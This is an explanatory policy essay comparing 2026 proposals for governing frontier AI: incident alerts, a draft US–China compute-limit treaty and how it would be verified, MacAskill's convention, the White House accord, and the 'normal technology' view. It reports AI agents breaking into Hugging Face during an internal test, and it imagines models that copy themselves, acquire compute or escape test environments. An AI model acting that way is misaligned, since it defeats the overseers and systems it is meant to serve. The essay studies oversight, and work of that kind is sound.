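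A better reply is to let others raise an incident first. WHO can question a country based on outside reports, as it did when it first asked about the cases in Wuhan. An AI agreement could likewise let the victim describe an intrusion and require the other government to answer within a day. The victim will sometimes have the first evidence, as happened at Hugging Face. A government that planned to stay silent would then have to either answer truthfully or lie on the record.

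An alert system also needs someone to answer. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials tried to reach their Chinese counterparts and could not. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thinks both countries could easily set up an alert mechanism but asks whether they will use it effectively. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends regular contact before an emergency. The hotline's operators stayed in regular contact by constantly testing the line. American and Chinese officials could do the same with practice alerts, which would reveal no secrets and would show each side how long the other takes to answer.

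## The case for international limits that can be verified

A government that receives an alert still needs a way to stop what it describes. Suppose the company in the hypothetical case from March reports its new research model, and officials in several countries agree that it is too dangerous to use. By then the model exists, and Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that the easiest moment for control has passed. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, but a few chips can run the finished model. Even if the company deleted the model, nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that no copy remains, because developers make many copies during training and the parameters of the top open-weight models take up only about one terabyte.

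Supporters of international limits therefore want governments to agree on the limits, and on how to verify them, before the warning comes. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. His argument applies to any government that might one day want to slow AI down, even one that does not share MIRI's expectation.

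### How governments could lose the ability to act

Barnett lists 15 developments that would weaken governments' ability to restrain AI, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse. Two are steady improvement in training methods and the discovery of a new way to build AI that needs far less compute. The other three are the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can copy itself and obtain computing power without human help. He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm itself or could substantially help to build another model that would.

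Another six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's dependence on ever better AI. Only four are properly reversible, and three of those are political: companies' lobbying, states' refusal to accept inspectors, and leaders' reluctance to punish violations. A government can reverse its position on inspectors within a week, but it cannot undo the spread of a training method.

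Barnett argues that nobody can see these points of no return in advance, which is his most awkward point for any early warning scheme. Researchers do not know how many untracked chips would be too many or, before training a model, what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act before there are clear signs. Taken alone, that reasoning could justify acting at any time, since it would have supported the same measures in 2020 as it does now. He replies that the first steps are cheap and halt nothing. Governments could require new chips to report their location, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, keep chip-making equipment in few countries and tell one another where their large data centres are. The case is strongest for finding out where the chips are, since even a government that never restricts AI would lose little by knowing.

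### The draft agreement

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) called for a global cap on AI compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) went further and provided the full text of an agreement in 15 articles. It uses "superintelligence" to mean AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, though the US government now uses the term differently. Barnett, one of its four authors, builds his own paper around the draft, so the two works don't independently support each other.

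The agreement would sort training by the amount of compute it uses:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling anybody.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must show its code and data to an international technical body, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement bans training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
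- People may keep using models that already exist, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a limit below current practice because nobody can use training compute to predict what a model will do, and because the same compute produces better models each year. They call their numbers guesses that need more study.

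To enforce the limits, countries would have to find the chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because a few companies dominate the industry. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print them.

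The agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Once the technical body had banned a line of research, nobody could fund, publish or teach it. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors would work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

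A council made up at first of the United States and China would run the agreement, and either country could veto any decision. If a country broke the rules, others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its facilities. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large clusters. The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending it, including a record of several years in which researchers reliably solve problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

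They do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they outline a gradual start in three stages. In the first, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips at home. In the second, they would open secure channels between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs. They would adopt binding limits in the third stage, only after testing verification methods together. The incident channel that the two governments announced in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but their statements do not commit them to the third.

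Scher and colleagues concede that the plan gives up useful AI capabilities, ends the American lead, imposes costs on industry and financial markets, risks leaking secrets and could help authoritarian governments. They also accept that there is no political will for it yet. They think the plan is worth these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. A reader who thinks the chance is far lower will find the plan hard to justify.

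One of their technical assumptions is already in doubt. They judged that the agreement would be sufficient if governments implemented it "today", and Scher and colleagues repeated this in the conference version of July 2026. But the plan lets existing models keep running because, as of August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. If Anthropic is roughly right that its model led 26% of research a year later, inspectors would also have to check how people use finished models, which Scher and colleagues think would be much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

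### A convention that waits for the explosion

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, would leave the decision on limits until later. *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), which he describes as work in progress, proposes that governments agree in advance on how to recognise the start of an intelligence explosion. They would choose a set of indicators, such as AI test scores, investment in AI and measures of the whole economy. A panel of leading experts would use the indicators only as guidelines when deciding whether the explosion had begun.

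The panel would need that discretion because the indicators could easily conflict. AI systems might be doing half the research at two companies, and investment might have doubled in a year, while economic growth had not changed. Growth would probably change last, so a panel that waited for it would declare the explosion too late. MacAskill wants the declaration to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over and before one country becomes far stronger than the rest, but late enough for politicians to see that the danger is close. He does not say who would appoint the experts or how many would have to agree.

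Once the panel made its declaration, the United States would pause frontier AI development for a month, as it had promised. Other countries could send delegates to a convention if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal AI models. The delegates would draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the protection of democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, and the rights of any AI systems that might be conscious. They could extend the pause if they needed more time. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say, much as it wrote most of the UN Charter, because this would make the plan more politically feasible.

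This plan is attractive because it requires little until the evidence is strong. The leading country would lose almost nothing by pausing for a month if it were several months ahead, and a formal declaration would give politicians a definite moment to act on. MacAskill accepts that the plan would fail if the explosion took only days or weeks, unless the pause began automatically. A reader of the proposal also objected that the panel might declare an explosion because AI had passed some benchmark when progress was not exploding, or that governments might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect dangers that build up gradually.

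Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has an AI system that can automate AI research, while MacAskill would stop at about the time such systems start to transform that research. Which plan is wiser depends largely on whether signs of an intelligence explosion appear before or after someone builds a model that nobody can reliably contain. If they appear afterwards, somebody could already have copied the model when delegates begin their month of negotiations.

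The convention also depends on countries proving that they have paused, and its delegates could not set up the necessary checks in a month. Inspectors cannot check data centres they have not located, so governments that prefer MacAskill's plan have the same reason as Barnett to support registering chips now.

### How to check compute

To estimate how much training a cluster could do, an inspector multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the time in seconds. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the inspector assumes 40% use. Over ninety days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the cluster could perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

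10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is about 30 times the level at which the agreement bans training. Even if the true rate of use were 20% or 60%, the total would be 1.6 or 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, still far above the limit. Timing is a bigger problem, because this cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in under three days. A monthly inspection would come too late, so the draft calls for continuous monitoring.

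Scher and colleagues made similar calculations for clusters of different sizes. They assumed 50% utilization and faster, less precise arithmetic, so their times are shorter.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | When authorities would register it | What would help foreign governments find it, besides whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
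| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, tracking of smugglers, satellites to some extent |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, tracking of smugglers |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, tracking of smugglers |

The last row conflicts with the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above the limit. The table's longer schedule is more believable, but small clusters could go unregistered for most of two years under it.

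Chip counts set an upper limit on what a country could train. Manufacturers know whom they sold to, and even secret government projects have usually bought their chips. But sales records don't show where smuggled chips end up, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A cluster of 100,000 could reach the banned level in about seven hours at 40% utilization. Chip counts also don't show what the chips are used for.

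Power use shows where large clusters are. Ten thousand H100s draw about seven megawatts, not counting cooling, and the substations and waste heat of a site that size are visible from above. Someone could disguise a data centre as another heavy user of electricity, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter. A cluster of a few hundred chips uses too little power to be found this way. At a known data centre, the pattern of power use gives some clues about what the chips are doing, but a meter reading alone would not prove whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

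Inspectors inside the building can verify more, because they can count the chips, check serial numbers and rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match. They can also check the cables connecting the chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but not train a large model. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work remains hard.

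The agreement lets a country request a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, up to 20 times a year in any one country, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this article, has a better rule. An inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and the country under suspicion has no vote.

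Whistleblowers can reveal what the other methods miss, including the purpose of a project and the existence of a site that nobody suspects. The draft offers them and their families asylum and cancels any contract that forbids them to speak. Whistleblowers are least likely to help when a project needs few people, for example when a small team is looking for a new training method on ordinary computers. A government may also suspect that a defector from a rival country is lying, and it would then need an inspection to find out.

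### The nuclear comparison

The model for much of this is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Countries declare their material and facilities, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. According to Scher and colleagues, the agency monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras, about 400 radiation and other sensors, and some 23,000 seals.

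The comparison with nuclear inspection works well for chips. Like enriched uranium, advanced chips are expensive physical objects that only a few plants can produce, and inspectors can count, seal and film them. The bargain is also similar, since a country that accepts inspection may keep the technology for peaceful use. Nuclear inspectors have had to rely on intelligence from governments to find undeclared material, and AI inspectors would need the same help.

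Tracking material, as the nuclear system does, works badly for AI models. Stealing plutonium leaves less in the store, but copying a model leaves the original in place. The compute needed for a given AI ability has also fallen by two thirds every year, unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb. The nuclear system has survived several failures: India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and built a bomb. Scher and colleagues think a single failure with superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so their proposed agreement would have to work much better than the nuclear system it copies.

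The IAEA also does most of its checking in countries that have promised never to have nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep theirs, including the United States and China. An AI agreement would have to begin with those two countries, which lead in AI, so the arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for that part of the agreement. Under START I, signed in 1991, each country admitted the other's inspectors to its missile bases despite deep distrust. But those inspectors counted missiles and warheads, and neither country had to let the other read its engineers' work.

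### Better algorithms and scattered chips

A fixed limit on compute weakens as training methods improve. According to Barnett, estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability range from 3-fold to 60-fold. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without telling an inspector. At the highest rate, the same drop would happen in less than 14 months.

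Scher and colleagues reply that this is why they would restrict research, although they dislike doing so. Their technical body could also test newly trained models and lower the limits if necessary. But lower limits would eventually cover home computers, which they do not want governments to monitor, so the plan depends on the research ban.

The precedents for such a ban are mixed. The United States has kept much nuclear weapons research secret since 1946. It also controlled exports of encryption software as a weapon until 1996, but the software spread abroad anyway. AI research looks more like encryption, because people can do some of it on ordinary computers and email the results. It would help at first that there are few leading researchers, but interviews with people would reveal less once AI systems do the research. Barnett accepts that restrictions on human researchers would then be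 far less effective.

A developer could also try to evade the rules by spreading training across small sites. Reaching 10^24 FLOP in 90 days would take 22 sites with 15 chips each, assuming the same chip speed and utilization as in the earlier example. The chips would cost about $10 million at 2025 prices. This would be illegal because the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would not be monitoring any of the sites. Training over ordinary internet connections would probably be slower and more expensive.

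Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or lowering the limit below 16 chips. Each would make monitoring more intrusive, and AI companies are still publishing better methods for scattered training. But with the methods of 2025, the 22 sites would train a model with only about a third of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Scattered training becomes a serious danger mainly if algorithms keep improving, so the research ban is even more important to the plan.

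### Secrets and power

Inspectors who can recognise forbidden training may also learn how a company trains its models or what a military data centre does. To limit this, the draft says inspectors would examine code and data on site, the facility would log their access, and they could not take data away. Military sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. This would protect secrets but leave the weakest checks where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

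Companies outside the United States and China have a further reason to worry, because the technical body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to both governments so that each could check compliance for itself. A French company that applied to train a medium-sized model would in effect be showing its plans to the governments of its two largest groups of competitors.

The same two countries would hold most of the power. Other members could recommend amendments, but only the council could adopt them. The draft also presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A country that broke the rules to train a large medical model could therefore face sanctions and eventually an attack, even if it had no such aim.

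Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse. If a private company built a controllable superintelligence, between one and ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, they would define each authority narrowly, share control between countries and make its use transparent. They also argue that writing rules for the use of force is safer than leaving each country to set its own.

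The draft sets sensible conditions for using force: an attack must be necessary and proportionate, the attacker must explain it publicly, and the attack must end when the threat does. The council would then review whether the attack met these conditions. But the council decides by consensus, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacking country agreed.

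## The case for national freedom and adaptation instead of global control

Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would decide together which AI research anyone in the world may do. The present US government rejects this idea. President Trump told Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

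Trump's objection to global control is about national power, while Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, oppose it because they expect AI to change society slowly enough for ordinary laws and defences to keep up. They disagree with the administration on liability. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, while the administration has relied mainly on promises.

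### Leadership as protection

The White House's AI plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), opens with a statement from Trump that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave the Wall Street Journal a fuller reason. He said that coming second would increase the risks from America's adversaries, including risks nobody has identified yet, and that the leading country is better able to deal with them (reported in The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar*, 2026).

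If an American company is the first to build a model that can find serious flaws in the software that runs power grids, American engineers can use it to repair the flaws before anyone else has a similar model. If a Chinese company builds one first, the Americans may not learn of the flaws until an attack causes a blackout. A treaty that slowed American companies would put their head start at risk, because Chinese companies might not slow down. Trump also argues that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI, so the government need not restrict the people who build it.

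This argument is strong when the danger comes from another country, but weaker when it comes from the technology itself, because the leader encounters new failures first. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a leading American company. Being ahead of China would not solve the problem raised by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote on 22 November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA.

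The administration accepts that AI has dangers. In Shenzhen Trump called it "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management. The administration also cooperates with other countries when this protects the American lead. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The incident channel with China also fits this position, since an alert does not limit what American companies may build.

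### What six companies promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is one page long. Trump signed it with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems.
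- An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text allows that governments may later turn the four steps into law.

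The best argument for the Accord is that it addresses what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer, when the leaders responsible for incident response had not heard of the message board that staff had seen weeks before. A team assigned to follow up such sightings, and a board committee that expected to hear about them, might have made sure those leaders knew. Six companies agreed to this in one day, whereas a law could have taken Congress years.

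Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of its four layers requires a company to tell the government what its auditor found, so a warning may reach only the board. Nor does any layer name a capability at which a company must pause. The layers also do not address the pace of development, although the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all called for slowing it in the weeks before the signing, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

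Some important companies are also missing from the accord. The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft had already agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, so not signing does not mean a company refuses all scrutiny.

### The Super Intelligence Force

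On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump told it to keep the United States in the lead and protect Americans' interests. It will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

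The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. Counting from the announcement, the report is due about 1 February 2027, after Trump's speech in Shenzhen. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force's charter requires it to review how the government learns of AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities".

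Officials have no existing federal power to make a company report a sharp improvement in an unreleased model's research ability. The force could recommend a new law as part of its wider advice on the government's role, but its charter doesn't direct it to do so.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect time to adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they think people can remain in control of it and its effects will arrive over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not mean unimportant.

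They separate four stages that other writers often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation, their term for application, turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through society, which may require new habits, new kinds of organisation and new laws. A sudden jump in invention need not cause a jump in the other stages, because each has its own limits on how fast it can move.

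Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

The risk of deadly mistakes further slows the development and use of AI. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly relying on the doctor's own diagnosis. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car that learns on real roads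 can kill somebody.

Some economic evidence supports them. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepted in 2026 that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked easy to automate.

If no single capability transforms society, there is less reason to watch for one. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor think this is weak evidence that AI can practise law, since exams reward recalling memorised knowledge, which language models do well. They would rather measure how many hours people use AI, whether it assists workers or replaces them, and how it performs when professionals try it on real work. By their standard, most indicators used in other monitoring schemes track invention and provide little information about AI's effects.

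Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits hospitals and factories better than it fits AI companies. An AI company can give its newest model to its own researchers without a regulator's approval, a new building or a customer. Anthropic's figures for code and research suggest that adoption there has been fast. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that even arbitrarily fast progress in methods would have to pass through the slower stages before it changed society. They also doubt that research is close to automation. *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay that reports early evidence, from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two case studies cannot settle the matter, but they are a useful check on AI companies' assessments of themselves.

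Their claim that risks arise mainly from deployment has held up less well, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, not in a commercial product.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Slow diffusion does not protect against attackers, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). A criminal can use a new model on the day it appears, without reorganising a company first. To deal with misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

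Much of the essay explains what policy should avoid. It calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens toolmakers instead of wrongdoers, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. The essay does not rule such measures out, but it calls for stronger justification the more of these features they have. A ban on large training runs would need a very strong justification, since it would stop work that has harmed nobody, including work on medicines.

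Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a ban would work. Inspectors have been able to hold back the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but the two argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are public, rival states can match the leading models within months, and open-weight models are only a few months behind.

Supporters of limits would answer that chips are the bottleneck, and for the largest training runs they are probably right today. But better training methods would reduce the need for chips, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this kind of escalation. They warn that a government that begins by restricting releases may end up controlling what people research and publish, and may want the same powers over the next technology.

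Their example of a better response is computer security. Programmers have long used "fuzzers", programs that feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs until something breaks. These tools find flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. Governments did not ban them, and defenders gained the most, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did. The wider transition to the internet was still painful, and for a time a 15-year-old could bring down some of the world's largest websites.

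Narayanan and Kapoor want experts to use the new AI models to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices, which now have little capacity to defend themselves. They also want rewards for reporting flaws to extend beyond tech companies' products. They would defend against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, tracking access to dangerous materials and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. An attacker helped by a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and these defences would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

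Advocates of resilience acknowledge that governments have done little to build it, because it requires legislators, agencies and thousands of local organisations to cooperate, and the American government is often bad at that. A president can restrict a few AI companies with one order, so restriction looks easier even where it would achieve less.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay in the Breakthrough Journal, draws a similar conclusion from the history of environmental debates. The essay claims no expertise in AI. It accepts that AI tools can do terrible damage, but expects the necessary remedies to be less sweeping than people who predict catastrophe think.

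### Their response to the 2026 incidents

In September, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the summer's events in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). They agree with security specialists that OpenAI took inadequate precautions, and they think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. However, they do not think controlling AI agents is a solved problem, because more capable agents will need better controls.

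They ask for research into those controls, tools that make existing research usable, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They also want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. If OpenAI had expected to pay for any damage, its managers would have had a stronger reason to investigate the message board in May. But liability cannot work if nobody can trace the agents, or if the harm is greater than the company could pay for.

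The essay goes further than the administration has. It describes standards for how companies govern themselves as a way to "pace the frontier", the phrase that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses for slowing AI development. It therefore accepts some slowing, as long as this comes from rules about care and not from a cap on capability.

### How each position uses monitoring

Both positions are compatible with monitoring AI capabilities. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration ordered a framework in June 2026 for testing whether advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and that officials completed it by early August. Companies can decline to take part. The tests serve national security, and a government that wants to lead in AI also needs to know how far ahead it is. Putting the head of the intelligence agencies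 in charge of AI policy should help the government find out, but he may be reluctant to publish a finding that makes an American company look dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor want monitoring mainly to help defenders. They support voluntary testing before release if it gives defenders more time, and they want the government to build early warning systems and pass information quickly to the organisations at risk. For example, if a test showed that a new model could break into a common type of hospital software, officials would tell hospitals which systems to repair first, without needing to know whether the model was a step towards superintelligence.

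The hypothetical research model from March would get little attention under either approach. The administration's tests measure hacking ability, while Narayanan and Kapoor would wait for signs that people outside the company were using the model or that its agents had done something harmful.

### Promises under competition

Suppose a company's auditor finds that a new model sometimes escapes from its test environment, and that fixing the problem would take six weeks. A rival is launching a similar model in ten days. The Accord requires the company's board to fix the problem, but no law sets a deadline, and the public may never see the auditor's report. Even directors who care about safety will be tempted to launch the model before fixing it.

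Evaluators have already experienced a milder version of this. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five working days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio got four, according to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A standard adopted by several evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies "have all the bargaining power" and thinks only a legal requirement for outside evaluation would change this.

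It is also hard to guarantee an evaluator's independence through promises alone. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for its first embedded evaluation, though Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's products to other firms. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would rule out a significant business relationship of that kind.

Companies have made similar promises before. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024), from the Biden administration, counted 15 AI companies that had made voluntary commitments in 2023, with Apple joining in July 2024. Those commitments included testing by independent experts before release. The industry promised outside assessment again in 2026 but still has no common standards for it, which suggests that promises alone do not create a reliable system. The administration can fairly reply that a voluntary start lets companies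 learn what works before Congress writes it into law, but this would be more convincing if the Accord had set a date for deciding on legislation.

### Threats that spread faster than defences

Resilience depends on defenders having enough time. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that models anyone can download trail the leading ones by a few months at most. Advanced models have sped up bug-fixing at Firefox, but a rural hospital may run old equipment that nobody can update without shutting down a ward. If repairs take a year and attackers get a capable model in four months, the hospital is exposed for eight months.

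Defenses against biological threats can take even longer to develop. Britain approved the first Covid-19 vaccine nearly 11 months after the coronavirus genome was published, and that was exceptionally fast. Screening DNA orders might stop an attacker earlier, but it has to catch every dangerous order.

Thompson's more basic objection is that AI is unlike earlier technologies because its abilities emerge during training and surprise even its developers, so people cannot prepare defences against abilities they don't expect. Jack Clark of Anthropic makes a related argument on his website that AI cannot be treated as normal if it advances as far as he thinks it will.

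Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that restrictions which delay misuse by only a few months do little good unless somebody uses that time to repair the hospital's systems. They also accept that restricting access to a model might help in the short run. The disagreement about misuse is therefore mostly over how long restrictions should last and who should pay for defences.

They have no similar reply about a system that nobody can control. They consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent, and they describe their forecast as the median outcome rather than a certainty. If that forecast is wrong, stronger hospital networks would not be enough.

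### Who gains from control

Critics of early control say that it can itself cause harm, for example by reducing competition. If a licence for each new model cost $5 million in tests, lawyers and delay, a company with billions in revenue would barely notice, but a start-up with $10 million would lose half its money before it had a customer. The established companies would then face fewer rivals and have more influence over the next set of rules.

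Voluntary schemes can have the same effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that officials discussed the cyber testing framework with the largest AI companies but kept its text private, and that smaller developers objected. A small company cannot easily prepare for tests it has not seen. The Accord also leaves the writing of future standards to the companies that signed it.

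Control also concentrates political power. A government that can approve or block models can favour its friends. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the US government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk as a worrying sign of official control over AI companies. The US administration opposes global control but has imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. An international body might be fairer, but the draft treaty would leave it under American and Chinese control. The R Street Institute (2023), a think tank that favours limited government, points to a looser alternative in which professional and non-governmental bodies develop norms and help countries coordinate.

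These objections count heavily against licences, bans on research and a single world authority, but much less against a duty to report. The strictest reporting rules that Chan and colleagues propose would apply to incumbents, not start-ups. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour requirements for transparency and auditing. A country could reject every international limit on AI and still require its largest companies to tell officials when an agent escapes.

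## The case for putting access and benefits first

Most countries have no AI company large enough to regulate, and they can neither build nor restrict a frontier model. Many of their governments worry less about what the next model might do than about whether their citizens will benefit from it. People who hold this view see exclusion as the main danger. If the countries that already lead in AI ran a warning system, other countries would learn about coming advances but have no part in them.

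Tammsaar, one of the Geneva dialogue's co-chairs, told UN News that AI is developing so fast that countries left behind may be unable to catch up. A government that waits for proof of AI's benefits could therefore act too late, as could one that waits for proof of its harms.

### How unequal access is

The United States and China hold about 90% of the world's largest AI computing clusters. Models are almost as concentrated. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites Oxford University research that found only 32 countries host data centres suitable for advanced AI development. American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, so even a country that hosts one may not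 control it.

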